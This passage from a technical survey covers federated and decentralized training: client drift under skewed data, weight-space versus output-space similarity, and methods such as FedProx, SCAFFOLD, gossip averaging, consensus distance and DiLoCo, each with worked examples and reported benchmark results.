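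Luo and colleagues penalized each client's classifier for moving away from the server's. At $\alpha=0.1$, this raised accuracy only from 58.6% to 59.0%. Retraining the finished model's classifier on pooled data instead raised it to 64.7%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the pooled data contained information that no client had. Still, the gain shows that the model's features were better than its accuracy with the biased classifier suggested.

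In *SpecGradFilter*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how drift is distributed across the parameters within each layer. They treated the layer's gradient as a list of numbers and split it into ten frequency bands. The lowest band holds patterns that change slowly along the list, such as a shift common to a whole filter. In a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, this band contained 51% of the disagreement between client gradients on nearly even data and 72% at $\alpha=0.1$, compared with the 10% that an even spread would give.

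When clients removed the lowest 5% of frequencies from their gradients, accuracy at $\alpha=0.1$ rose from 58% to 78%. When the gradient entries were randomly reordered before filtering, accuracy was 57%. The gain therefore depends on how the weights are arranged, which a single distance over all weights does not capture.

Filtering only the deep convolutional layers gave most of the gain, while filtering only the classifier gave almost none. This seems to contradict Luo and colleagues, but the filter works only where neighbouring weights in the list are related, and those in a classifier may not be. Filtering also added 5 points on nearly even data, so label skew can't be the only source of the drift it removes.

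### Far apart with the same function

Suppose a network takes one number $x$ and has two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The first unit has input weight 3 and output weight 1, and the second has input weight 1 and output weight −2. For positive $x$, the network computes $3x-2x=x$. Swapping the units along with their weights changes the weight vector, with input weights listed first, from $(3,1,1,-2)$ to $(1,3,-2,1)$. The network still computes the same function, but the distance between the two vectors is 5.1, or 132% of the original vector's length.

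Their average is $(2,2,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, which computes $-2x$. Averaging two models that agree on every input can thus produce a model that is wrong on every positive input. Methods for merging separately trained networks often try to align the units first.

The hidden units in a layer of ten can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. *Perspective* (2017) points out that reordering them changes the network's distance to any other network but not its predictions, and that some networks also allow sign changes with the same effect. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls the set of all weights that produce a given function that function's neutral space. Replicas in a federated round start from the same weights, so a complete exchange of units is unlikely and distance is less misleading. Distance is a much less useful guide to differences in behaviour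 for models that were initialized separately.

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, tracked three networks as they trained on the same images from different random initial weights. The networks' weights started far apart and moved further apart. Their outputs started almost alike, changed in nearly the same way early in training, and diverged only later.

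### Close together with different functions

A small change in a model's weights can greatly change its behaviour if the change is in the right direction. For example, a classifier might have 10,000 weights of 1 or −1, multiply each by an input of 1 or −1, and answer "yes" if the sum of the products is positive. A typical sum has a size of about 100. Moving every weight by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the sum for one particular input changes the weight vector by only 2% of its length, but it lowers that sum by 200, which turns a typical "yes" into a clear "no". The sum for an unrelated input changes by only about 2. Fine-tuning the classifier on that one particular input, labelled "no", moves the weights in exactly this direction.

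Depth can enlarge the effect of small weight changes on a network's output. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) bounds the relative change in output using a product with one factor for each layer's relative change. If 50 layers each change by 2%, each factor is 1.02 and the product is about 2.7. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) describes random deep networks in which a slight change to an early layer produces a very different function. Both results rule out treating a short distance between weights as a guarantee of similar behaviour, though neither shows that ordinary fine-tuning has such large effects.

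Benjamin and colleagues measured how distance between weights relates to distance between outputs during training on CIFAR-10. A given change in the weights altered the outputs more early in training than later. Distance from the starting weights tracked distance in outputs, but between successive passes over the data, the two distances were negatively correlated for most of training.

### Measuring behaviour

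The crudest comparison is the difference in accuracy. Two models that are each 90% accurate have a difference of zero, although they may make the same mistakes or entirely different ones. *Disagreement* separates these cases. It is the share of $N$ common inputs on which the top answers of models A and B differ:

$$\text{disagreement}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat y_A(x_i)\ne\hat y_B(x_i)\right]$$

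Measuring disagreement between two models requires neither correct labels nor access to the weights. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, notes that the possible range of disagreement depends on the models' accuracy. If their error rates are $e_A$ and $e_B$, disagreement must lie between $|e_A-e_B|$ and $e_A+e_B$, or 100% if that sum is larger. A disagreement of 15% is therefore three quarters of the maximum for two 90% accurate models, but only 15% of the maximum for two 44% accurate ones. One correction rescales disagreement to this range. Another, Cohen's kappa, accounts for agreement by chance, which matters for skewed replicas. If two models independently answer "ship" for 90% of images and "frog" for the rest, they will agree 82% of the time without having learned anything in common.

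Comparing only the models' top answers leaves out their confidence. If "frog" is the only alternative, a shift from 51% to 49% for "ship" counts as full disagreement, while a shift from 99% to 51% counts as none. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the full probabilities by measuring how far each model's output is from the average of the two. It is much higher for the large shift and close to zero for the small one, even though a small shift can change the decision.

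CKA measures internal similarity and can also miss conflicting answers completely. If the "ship" and "frog" outputs are exchanged in one of two identical networks, every layer still has a CKA of 1, because reordering a layer's outputs leaves $XX^T$ unchanged. Yet the two networks now give different answers for every image that either one classifies as a ship or a frog. Measuring disagreement between their predictions detects this conflict, but doesn't show whether the cause is a difference in skill, knowledge or goals.

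With many replicas, pairwise figures can also understate how often the group disagrees. Suppose each of ten replicas differs from the others on its own separate 1% of inputs. Any two then disagree on 2% of inputs, but at least one replica differs from the rest on 10%. The survey lists a measure of this wider disagreement, called ambiguity, which counts the inputs on which at least one pair differs.

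All these measures depend on the choice of inputs. Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples are enough to estimate the average distance between two functions to within a few per cent. But an accurate estimate of the average can still miss rare differences. If two replicas differ on only one input in 10,000, a random test of 500 inputs has a 95% chance of finding no difference.

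## Methods that hold replicas together during training

Averaging more often or taking smaller steps limits drift, but gives up some of the communication savings that justify local training. Researchers have therefore tried to keep many local steps and instead change each client's loss, the direction of its steps, its data, or what the server does with the results.

### Penalizing distance from the shared model

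Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced FedProx, which adds a penalty to each client's loss. In a round that starts from the shared weights $w_t$, client $k$ approximately minimizes

$$h_k(w) = F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\|w-w_t\|^2$$

The penalty adds $\mu(w-w_t)$ to the gradient, which pulls the replica back toward the shared model more strongly the further it has moved.

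This reduces drift by reducing how much each client learns. In the two-client example, a client that minimizes $h_k$ exactly covers a fraction $a_k/(a_k+\mu)$ of the distance to its own optimum, which gives these values:

| $\mu$ | Average settles at (joint optimum: 3) | Remaining distance removed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.40 | 63% |
| 10 | 2.87 | 16% |
| 100 | 2.99 | 2% |

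At $\mu=10$, a full round of local training makes less progress than one plain gradient step of size 0.1, which removes 20% of the distance to the global optimum and has no bias. Li, Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence rates are no better than those of distributed SGD without local steps. For convex losses and exact local minimization, their theory suggests a $\mu$ of about $6LB^2$, where $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature and $B$, which is at least 1, measures how much client gradients differ. In the example, $\mu$ would then be at least 18, and the clients would move only 5% and 14% of the way to their own optima.

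FedProx also accepts partial work from slow devices. In the paper's simulations, each chosen device was assigned 20 passes over its data, and in the hardest setting 90% of them had time for fewer. Federated Averaging discarded the slow devices' work, while FedProx included it in the average. The paper reports a gain of 22 percentage points in test accuracy in highly heterogeneous settings. Some of this gain probably comes from including the partial work, because training was already faster and more stable with $\mu=0$. A positive $\mu$ helped further on skewed data and kept some runs from diverging, though it could slow training on IID data.

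In these experiments' synthetic datasets, each device labelled its inputs by its own randomly drawn rule, so the devices' answers conflicted, which is unusual in this literature. The goal was still to learn one global rule. The penalty made that training more stable, but this doesn't show that the resulting rule suited any particular device.

### Correcting the direction of each step

SCAFFOLD tries to remove the drift without holding the replicas back. Each client $k$ stores a correction $c_k$, which estimates its own gradient, and the server stores the average correction $c$. All of them can start at zero. A round has four steps:

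1. The server sends $w$ and $c$ to the participating clients.
2. Each client starts from $w_k=w$ and takes $H$ local steps of the form $w_k \leftarrow w_k-\eta\,(g_k(w_k)-c_k+c)$, where $g_k$ is the gradient on its current batch. Subtracting $c_k$ removes the client's own usual pull, and adding $c$ replaces it with the average pull of all clients.
3. The client computes a new correction, $c_k^+ = c_k-c+(w-w_k)/(H\eta)$. The last term is the average direction of its $H$ steps, so $c_k^+$ is simply the average of the gradients it computed in this round.
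4. The client sends back its changes in weights and correction. The server averages the weight changes and adds the result to $w$. It can first multiply the result by a separate server step size, which Karimireddy and colleagues set to 1 in their experiments. It also adds the correction changes to $c$, after dividing their sum by the total number of clients, including the absent ones.

In step 3 the client can instead use its gradient at the shared weights $w$. Karimireddy and colleagues say this can be more stable, but it requires another pass over the data.

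The joint optimum in the two-client example is 3, where the clients' gradients are 3 and −3. If the corrections are also 3 and −3, then $c=0$. Client 1's update direction is $3-3+0=0$ and client 2's is $-3+3+0=0$, so neither client moves, however many local steps it takes.

The clients have to learn these corrections. If they start at 3 with corrections of zero and take ten steps of size 0.1, the first round is the same as Federated Averaging and moves the average to 2.51. The next four rounds raise it to 2.66, 2.82, 2.92 and 2.96, whereas Federated Averaging would continue down to 2.39.

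For smooth losses, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that SCAFFOLD converges at a rate that doesn't depend on how much the client gradients differ. But a small bias remains when the gradients are noisy, and Mangold and colleagues show that adding clients doesn't reduce it.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested SCAFFOLD on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, with 100 clients, 20 of which took part in each round. When the data was sorted by label and clients made five passes per round, a linear classifier reached 50% accuracy in 152 rounds with SCAFFOLD and 428 with Federated Averaging. When 10% of each client's data was random, SCAFFOLD needed 20 rounds and Federated Averaging needed 34. With fully random data, both needed 10. The advantage was smaller for a two-layer neural network, which after 1,000 rounds on sorted data reached 80.1% accuracy with SCAFFOLD and 78.7% with Federated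 Averaging.

### Sharing some data

Zhao and colleagues changed the clients' data instead. They divided 40,000 CIFAR-10 images among ten clients so that each had only one class, and kept a separate, class-balanced set of images on the server. In their best-known configuration, the server held 4,000 images, trained a starting model on them to about 60% accuracy, and sent each client this model and a random half of those images. Federated Averaging then reached about 73% accuracy, compared with 44% without shared data.

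Zhao and colleagues describe this as a gain of about 30 points from 5% shared data, counting the 2,000 shared images against the clients' combined 40,000. But each client had only 4,000 images of its own, so the shared images made up a third of its training set. Training on the server's images alone also gave 60% accuracy, so the clients' private data added about 13 points. The result fits the earlier relation between skew and accuracy. The shared images lower each client's earth mover's distance from 1.8 to about 1.2, for which their other experiments would imply an accuracy between 74% and 78%.

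Li, Sahu and colleagues object that a shared dataset takes effort to collect or generate, and that building it from clients' own data would violate their privacy. The shared examples also need labels, and when clients disagree about the right answer, whoever labels the examples favors some clients' answers over others'.

### Changing the server's step

The server can treat the average change in weights as an outer gradient and apply a more elaborate optimizer to it, as DiLoCo does. Write $\Delta_t$ for the old shared weights minus the average of the returned ones. Sen and colleagues describe a method, Fed-EF-AMS, whose server step uses both momentum and adaptive step sizes. With the sign of $\Delta_t$ chosen here, it is

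$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\Delta_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\Delta_t^2$$

$$\hat v_t=\max(v_t,\hat v_{t-1}),\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_s\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t+\epsilon}}$$

where the operations apply to each weight separately. The momentum $m_t$ smooths out changes that differ from round to round, and dividing by the root of $\hat v_t$ gives smaller steps to weights whose updates have been large. The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how long earlier rounds count, $\eta_s$ is the server's step size, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

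No such optimizer removes the bias from drift by itself. In the two-client example with ten local steps of size 0.1, the outer gradient is zero at 2.39, so the server stops there whatever its step size. Such an optimizer can help indirectly by making small local steps practical. With steps of size 0.01, the average settles at 2.93, and if the server multiplies the average change by five, each round removes about 90% of the remaining distance instead of 18%. Mangold and colleagues object that combining small local steps with a large server step essentially turns local training back into mini-batch SGD.

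FedNova also changes the server's update, to correct for unequal amounts of local work. If client 1 takes four times as many small steps as client 2, it moves about four times as far for the same gradient, and plain averaging settles near 1.71 instead of 3. Dividing each client's change by its number of steps restores the intended weighting.

### Matching outputs on common inputs

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. To use it between clients, the server distributes a set of $N$ inputs, which need no labels. Each client sends back its predicted probabilities for them, the server averages these into $\bar p$, and each client then trains on

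$$F_k(w)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p(x_i)\,\|\,p_w(x_i)\big)$$

where $p_w$ gives the client's own predictions, KL measures how far they are from the average, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of agreement. For 10,000 inputs and ten classes, a client sends 100,000 numbers, compared with 1.7 million for the weights of the digit-recognition network in McMahan and colleagues' experiments.

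Averaging outputs avoids the problem of rearranged units. For the two networks in the earlier example, averaging the weights gave $-2x$, but averaging the outputs gives the correct $x$. It also lets clients use networks of different sizes.

However, the method depends on how informative the clients' predictions are on the common inputs. If each of ten clients has seen only one class, different from the others', and predicts that class for every input, the average is 10% for every class on every input, and the clients can't learn anything from it. When the clients' answers truly conflict, the average is the same compromise that joint training would produce.

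### Comparisons with plain averaging

*How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization* (Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) proposes an explanation for why SCAFFOLD, despite its guarantees, often does no better than Federated Averaging on deep networks. SCAFFOLD corrects each step with gradients from the previous round, so the correction is accurate only if the gradients have changed little since then. The change is at most proportional to the product of the step size, the number of local steps and the sharpness (the largest curvature of the loss in any direction), so the guarantees require this product to be small.

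In ordinary training on one machine with step size $\eta$, sharpness tends to rise to about $2/\eta$, beyond which gradient steps overshoot the minimum and land farther from it than they started. Khandelwal and colleagues found similar behaviour when eight clients trained small networks on CIFAR-10. Sharpness levelled off at a value inversely proportional to the step size and almost independent of the number of local steps. Halving the step size therefore roughly doubles the sharpness, leaving their product about the same. Taking more local steps, however, makes the corrections less accurate.

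Their measurements support this. After they removed long-term trends, SCAFFOLD's error in estimating the joint gradient had correlations with sharpness between 0.54 and 0.81, compared with −0.16 to 0.16 for Federated Averaging. Federated Averaging reached a lower training loss than SCAFFOLD in all six CIFAR-10 configurations. On handwritten digits, where sharpness fell during training, SCAFFOLD's loss was lower by a factor of at least seven. The two datasets differ in more than sharpness, though, and the experiments used full-batch gradients and networks of at most seven layers. SCAFFOLD also needed a step size of 0.01, compared with 0.05 for Federated Averaging, which may account for some of its slower progress on CIFAR-10.

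Recent comparisons do not rank these methods consistently. *FedSPC* (2026) tested four combinations of dataset and network at three levels of skew. At $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, SCAFFOLD beat plain averaging in seven of eight cases by 2 to 6 points. At $\alpha=0.01$, the strongest skew, it beat plain averaging in only two of four. FedProx stayed within 1.4 points of plain averaging in all twelve cases. *FedVSR* (2025), a study of video enhancement, found SCAFFOLD's results more variable on skewed data, though it compared SCAFFOLD with its own method.

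In *Med-MMFL* (2026), a healthcare benchmark, FedProx came first in 7 of 16 settings, mostly with non-IID data, while Federated Averaging and SCAFFOLD did best mainly with IID data. In *FedIncome* (2026), which predicts loan applicants' incomes, Federated Averaging and FedNova did best by contrast, FedProx was somewhat weaker, and SCAFFOLD was far behind. Training lasted only ten rounds with some clients absent, which gives SCAFFOLD little time to estimate its corrections. FedAdam, which uses an adaptive server step, lost more accuracy than the other methods on data from a later period.

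A method's settings may matter as much as the choice of method. Karimireddy and colleagues fixed FedProx's penalty weight $\mu$ at 1 and found the method slower than plain averaging in every test, but noted that tuning could improve it. *ATR-Bench* (2025) uses a $\mu$ of 0.01, a penalty a hundred times weaker. Well-tuned Federated Averaging is therefore a strong alternative to any of the corrections for a new application.

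### Absent clients and old corrections

When only some clients take part in a round, that round minimizes the average loss of those clients. If the server picks them at random, this adds noise but favours no client in the long run. If availability depends on the data, as when phones in one time zone charge at the same hour, the model becomes biased toward whichever group trained last. Sen and colleagues describe a scheme in which groups of clients train in a fixed order. They report accuracy gains of 5 to 10% over standard Federated Averaging on skewed data, but also oscillations when there are many groups. They add that clients too slow to train the whole model can train just its last layers, which still worked when clients trained as little as 2% of the model.

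Absence is a particular problem for SCAFFOLD because a returning client still has the correction from the last round it joined. In Karimireddy and colleagues' test on sorted data, SCAFFOLD reached 45% accuracy in 143 rounds with 20 clients per round and in 790 rounds with one. Plain averaging took 179 rounds with 20 clients and had not reached 45% after 1,000 rounds with one. The corrections therefore remained useful even though a client returned only about once every 100 rounds.

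The method suits hospitals and banks better than phones, because most phones take part in training only once and would never use a correction they had stored.

Corrections are also as large as the model. SCAFFOLD doubles the traffic by sending one with the weights each way, and every client has to store its own. *Subspace Optimization for Efficient Federated Learning under Heterogeneous Data* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes training in a small random subset of directions that changes every round and sending only the matching part of each correction. This cuts traffic, but the full corrections still take up main memory.

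### Letting the models differ

All the methods so far optimize a chosen joint objective, but reaching its optimum doesn't show that the objective was a good choice. In the two-client example, SCAFFOLD finds the point 3 because both clients count equally. Client 1 has a loss of 4.5 there and client 2 a loss of 1.5, although each could reach zero alone. If client 1 counted three times as much as client 2, the joint optimum would be 2. Plain averaging with unlimited local steps settles at 2 when the clients count equally, so the model that is biased under equal weighting would be optimal under this one. Li, Sahu and colleagues themselves write that fitting a single global model would be ill-advised if the clients' distributions were entirely unrelated.

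Personalized federated learning lets clients use different models. FedRep shares the layers that extract features, while each client keeps its own final layer. FedBABU also shares the feature layers, but keeps the final layer fixed during federated training and adapts the model to each client afterwards. Ditto trains a complete personal model for each client, with a penalty on its distance from the shared model. FedProx uses the same penalty but averages the resulting models, whereas Ditto's clients keep them. With a shared model at 3 and a penalty weight of 1, the two clients' personal models would reach 1.5 and 3.75, and their average loss would fall from 3 to 0.61.

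The benefit depends on how much the clients differ. *FedSPC* gives these accuracies for one of its datasets with a ResNet-34, a standard image network:

| Skew ($\alpha$) | Federated Averaging | SCAFFOLD | Ditto | FedBABU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.5% | 46.4% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| 0.1 | 56.9% | 61.7% | 74.4% | 78.8% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 67.5% | 62.0% | 68.2% |

Personal models gain most under extreme skew, probably because each then has only a few classes to tell apart. A personal model that is 83% accurate for a client with two main classes might be useless for another client. At $\alpha=1$, Ditto no longer beat plain averaging in three of the four combinations. Each client then has a more varied task, and a personal model that relies heavily on local data learns from fewer examples.

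As a compromise, clustered federated learning has the server group similar clients and train one model per group. If people in two regions follow the same phrase with different words, a separate model for each region can learn the right prediction. However, the server usually judges similarity by comparing gradients, which also differ between clients whose data are compatible. Separating a client with photographs of ships from one with photographs of frogs would deprive both of useful examples. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) found clustering slightly less accurate than FedProx in a simulation, at 83.8% against 85.0%, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence that FedProx is better. It also notes that comparing every pair of clients requires much more computation as their number grows. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 clients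 and about 500 billion among a million.

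## Replicas that synchronize without a central server

The methods in the previous section rely on a server. In decentralized learning, agents average their models only with their neighbours, so the models still differ after each exchange and the agents start the next round of local training from different parameters.

### Gossip averaging on a ring

Suppose there are $m$ agents, and write $\theta_k$ for the weights of agent $k$. In the simplest form of gossip averaging, every agent takes one gradient step and then mixes the result with its neighbours' results:

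$$\theta_k \leftarrow \sum_{l=1}^{m} W_{kl}\,\big(\theta_l-\eta\, g_l(\theta_l)\big)$$

The entry $W_{kl}$ of the mixing matrix $W$ is the share of agent $l$'s weights in agent $k$'s new weights, and it is zero if the two are not neighbours. Each row adds up to one, so every agent ends up with an average. Each column also adds up to one, so all agents count equally and mixing doesn't change the overall average. If every entry is $1/m$, one exchange makes all agents identical, as averaging on a server would.

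Now arrange the agents in a ring, where each gives a share of one third to itself and to each of its two neighbours. How fast they come to agree depends on the pattern of their disagreement. If the agents are alternately 1 above and 1 below the average, an agent at 1 has two neighbours at −1 and moves to −⅓, so one exchange removes two thirds of the disagreement. But if the disagreement forms one smooth wave around the ring, with half the agents above the average and half below, each agent's neighbours are close to its own position and mixing changes little. This pattern shrinks most slowly, by a factor per exchange of

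$$\lambda=\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cos\frac{2\pi}{m}$$

With 8 agents the factor is 0.805, so the disagreement halves in about three exchanges. With 32 agents the factor is 0.987, and halving takes 54 exchanges.

Local training adds disagreement before each exchange. If it adds the same amount $d$ in this pattern every time, the total $D$ grows until mixing removes as much as training adds. At that point $D=\lambda D+d$, so $D=d/(1-\lambda)$, which is about $5d$ with 8 agents and $78d$ with 32.

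Drift that is random and independent from round to round partly cancels, so it accumulates only 1.7-fold and 6.3-fold. It also helps to place agents with very different data next to each other, because neighbours with similar data drift in similar directions and produce the slow wave.

Agents can also exchange weights several times per round, but a ring of 32 agents needs 17 exchanges to mix as well as a ring of 8 does in one. Changing partners works better, because when agents average their weights in random pairs, each exchange roughly halves the squared disagreement, however many agents there are.

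### Consensus distance

The consensus distance $\Xi$ is the typical distance of the agents from their own average $\bar\theta$. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning*, define it by

$$\Xi^2=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|\theta_k-\bar\theta\|^2$$

They prove that if the gradients change slowly, $\Xi^2$ is at most of the order of

$$(1-p)\,\eta^2\left(\frac{\phi^2}{p^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{p}\right)$$

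Here $\phi^2$ is the mean squared size of the agents' full gradients, $\sigma^2$ is the variance that random batches add, and $p$ is the share of squared disagreement that an exchange removes in the worst case. On the ring, $p=1-\lambda^2$, which is 0.35 for 8 agents and 0.025 for 32. The division by $p^2$ reflects how constant drift accumulates, and the division by $p$ reflects how random drift accumulates. Skewed data increase the consensus distance because the agents' gradients are not zero even at the joint optimum.

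As the two-client examples showed, replicas can be far apart without harm to their average. Kong and colleagues show that decentralized training converges at the same rate as centralized training if the distance always satisfies

$$\Xi^2\le\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{Lm}+\frac{\|\nabla f(\bar\theta)\|^2}{8L^2}$$

where $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature. They call this limit the critical consensus distance. Centralized training also has errors from random batches, so a little disagreement doesn't slow convergence noticeably.

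Their main experiments trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, with identically distributed data on every agent. The agents exchanged weights after every step, so their models could differ only because mixing was incomplete. The table compares the ring's accuracy with that of exact averaging and gives the accumulation calculated for shares of one third.

| Agents | Accumulation of constant drift | Exact averaging | Ring |
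|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20-fold | 92.9% | 92.4% |
| 32 | 78-fold | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| 64 | 312-fold | 92.7% | 89.6% |

Kong and colleagues then asked when during training the disagreement matters. Their schedule had three phases, with the step size divided by ten after half and again after three quarters of training. In each run they used the ring in only one phase and averaged exactly in the other two. Within the ring phase, they added exchanges until the consensus distance fell to a chosen fraction of its usual maximum. With 64 agents, the final accuracies were:

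| Phase on the ring | No limit on distance | Half the maximum | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.31% | 92.18% | 92.45% |
| Second | 93.14% | 92.94% | 92.79% |
| Third | 92.23% | 92.50% | 92.60% |

Neither exact averaging in the later phases nor a longer first phase made up for the damage done by disagreement in the first phase. With 32 agents, extending that phase from 150 to 250 passes over the data raised accuracy from 91.8% to 92.0%, while halving the distance raised it to 92.4%. In the second phase, disagreement seemed to help slightly, perhaps because it acts as useful noise. The gain over exact averaging was 0.4 points with 64 agents, but with 32 it was within the variation between runs.

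Kong and colleagues therefore recommend communicating more early in training. With 32 agents, limiting the consensus distance to a quarter of its maximum in the first phase alone was enough to match exact averaging. The step size probably explains much of this, because consensus distance is roughly proportional to it. As the step size shrinks in later phases, the agents move closer together without extra communication.

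### One average at the end

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents with skewed data and very little contact. The main experiments used 32 agents and others used 16, with 4,096 images per agent and label skew at $\alpha=0.1$. Training lasted 300 rounds of 100 local steps. In each round, an agent had a probability of 0.2 of averaging its weights with one random other agent, or about 60 exchanges over the run. Between exchanges, an agent took 500 steps on average, or about 16 passes over its own data at the usual batch size of 128.

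The experiments used two networks, a ResNet-18 with random initial weights and a CLIP ViT-B/32 pretrained on pictures paired with text. Both were trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes. The score was the average accuracy of the agents' individual models on all agents' data.

By this measure, the local models did almost as badly as models trained without communication. But when all the agents averaged their weights once after the last round, accuracy rose steeply to near the level of federated learning. If each full average counts as two model transfers per agent, this took about 62 transfers per agent instead of 600. When the agents had not communicated during training, the final averaged model was useless. In a test on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, that model's accuracy stayed close to zero throughout.

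The effect also appeared with milder skew, with other optimizers, and when the agents communicated along a fixed ring. The final average doesn't require a server, since a few rounds of gossip worked about as well. The paper presents its results mostly as curves, so the remaining gap to federated learning is hard to quantify. Its first version, *A Single Merging Suffices* (2025), claimed that one merge matches server-based training, while the later version claims only that it comes close. All the tests used image data with label skew, so the agents' differences were largely compatible.

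### Mergeability without consensus

Zhu and colleagues call a set of models mergeable if some weighted average of them has a joint loss no higher than the same weighted average of their separate joint losses:

$$f\Big(\sum_k a_k\theta_k\Big)\le\sum_k a_k f(\theta_k)$$

Taken literally, the definition makes every set of models mergeable, because the shares $a_k$ can give all the weight to one model. It is useful only if the shares are fixed in advance, for example by making them equal. The inequality then always holds for bowl-shaped losses. In the biased two-client example, the replicas end a round with joint losses of 7.7 and 3.9, an average of 5.8, and their merged model has a loss of 3.37. The replicas are therefore mergeable, even though the merged model misses the optimum of 3 and the clients' answers conflict. For neural networks the inequality can fail, as it does for the two networks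 with swapped hidden units.

Zhu and colleagues plotted 16 agents' models as the corners of a regular polygon and calculated the joint loss of the models' weighted averages inside it. The loss was high near the corners and low in the middle, and they describe the agents as lying on a high-loss ring around a low-loss basin. The ring shape comes from placing the models at the corners of a polygon, but the plot does show that the agents had not reached consensus and that the loss fell toward their average.

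A plausible explanation is that each agent's recent training biases its model toward the classes common in its own data, and averaging the models partly cancels these biases. That would fit Luo and colleagues' finding that a federated model's features can be much better than its biased classifier suggests.

Many of the agents started from different random weights, which normally prevents simple averaging, but gossip probably removed this obstacle early. Averaging with a random partner halves an agent's squared distance from the mean on average. If an agent does this with probability 0.2 each round, its squared distance falls by about 10% per round. After 50 rounds, only 7% of the initial distance would remain if local training didn't push the agents apart again. They would then be similar to models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. A common start isn't sufficient, however, since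 the CLIP models all began from the same pretrained weights and their average was still poor when they trained entirely alone.

Poor local accuracy before the merge doesn't show that the 60 earlier exchanges had little effect, because local training can evidently hide most of the benefit of averaging within a short time. In other runs, Zhu and colleagues let all 16 agents average fully for a limited number of rounds. Accuracy jumped at once, but dropped quickly when the agents returned to sparse gossip. These results weaken their argument that the exchanges can't simply have added up to a gradual global average, since the local models would then have performed better before the merge.

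### Whether disagreement can speed up training

Zhu and colleagues also offer a theory of why the merged model does well. When the agents are spread out around their average, they measure gradients at different points. The average of these gradients is approximately

$$\nabla f(\bar\theta)+\tfrac12\nabla\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 f(\bar\theta)\,\Gamma\big)$$

where the matrix $\Gamma$ describes how far the agents are spread in each direction. The trace in the second term measures the curvature of the loss in those directions. Earlier analyses, including the one that Kong and colleagues use, treat this disagreement purely as an error.

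The new proof assumes that moving downhill on the loss leads to regions of higher curvature, as researchers often observe in deep learning. The second term then points partly against the first and shortens the step. If the step size is between $1/L$ and $2/L$, a shorter step improves the guaranteed progress because the full step overshoots. The benefit grows with the square of the consensus distance and the remaining error with its cube, so the benefit outweighs the error when the distance is moderate. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the merged model can match the convergence rate of fully synchronized SGD. If the replicas never communicate, nothing limits the distance and the guarantee fails.

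This explains less than it seems to. In the same bound, reducing the step size to $1/L$ would also prevent steps that are too long. The theorem also assumes that all agents start from the same weights, although in most of the experiments they don't. More seriously, the approximation comes from earlier work on identically distributed data and treats every agent's gradient as a gradient of the joint loss, so the theory leaves out the bias that skewed data can cause. In the two-client example with unequal curvatures, the approximation predicts that the average stays at 3 during the second step, but it moves to 2.97.

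### Communicating early or late

Zhu and colleagues recommend concentrating communication late in training. They divided training into 10 or 20 windows and used full averaging in only one, with sparse gossip in all other rounds. Final accuracy was better when the full-averaging window came later. Their theory supports this, because the permitted consensus distance shrinks as the joint gradient does.

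Kong and colleagues' critical distance also shrinks with the joint gradient, so the two theories don't explain the opposite advice. Differences between the experiments matter more. When the agents have identical data, they all train on the joint task, and a good start benefits them for the rest of training. With skewed data, each agent keeps moving toward its own classes until the end, and only a late average corrects this. The score also favours late communication, since it tests the agents' own models, which lose accuracy soon after full averaging stops. Zhu and colleagues consider the two results compatible because local and joint performance are the same when data are identical.

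Their windows don't show that early contact is unnecessary, because the agents kept gossiping throughout the rest of training. A direct test would start the gossip only after a long period of separate training, when the agents' models may already be too different to average.

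## Large language models trained with rare synchronization

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for training one language model on several clusters of chips connected by slow links. Unlike gossip methods, DiLoCo uses a central average, but its replicas may take hundreds of steps between averages.

### One round of DiLoCo

In each round, every replica starts from the shared weights $w_t$ and takes $H$ steps alone, usually with AdamW, an optimizer that scales each weight's step using running averages of its gradients and their squares. The clusters average the resulting outer gradients into $\Delta$. A second optimizer then updates a running total $v$ and the shared weights:

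$$v \leftarrow 0.9\,v+\Delta,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-0.7\,(\Delta+0.9\,v)$$

The replicas don't share AdamW's running averages. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronizing these too, which tripled the traffic without a significant improvement.

The second optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which amplifies changes that recur from round to round. Plain weight averaging would subtract $\Delta$. With momentum, if $\Delta$ were the same in every round, $v$ would grow to $10\Delta$ and the shared model would move by $7\Delta$ per round, compared with only about $\Delta$ if $\Delta$ changed sign every round.

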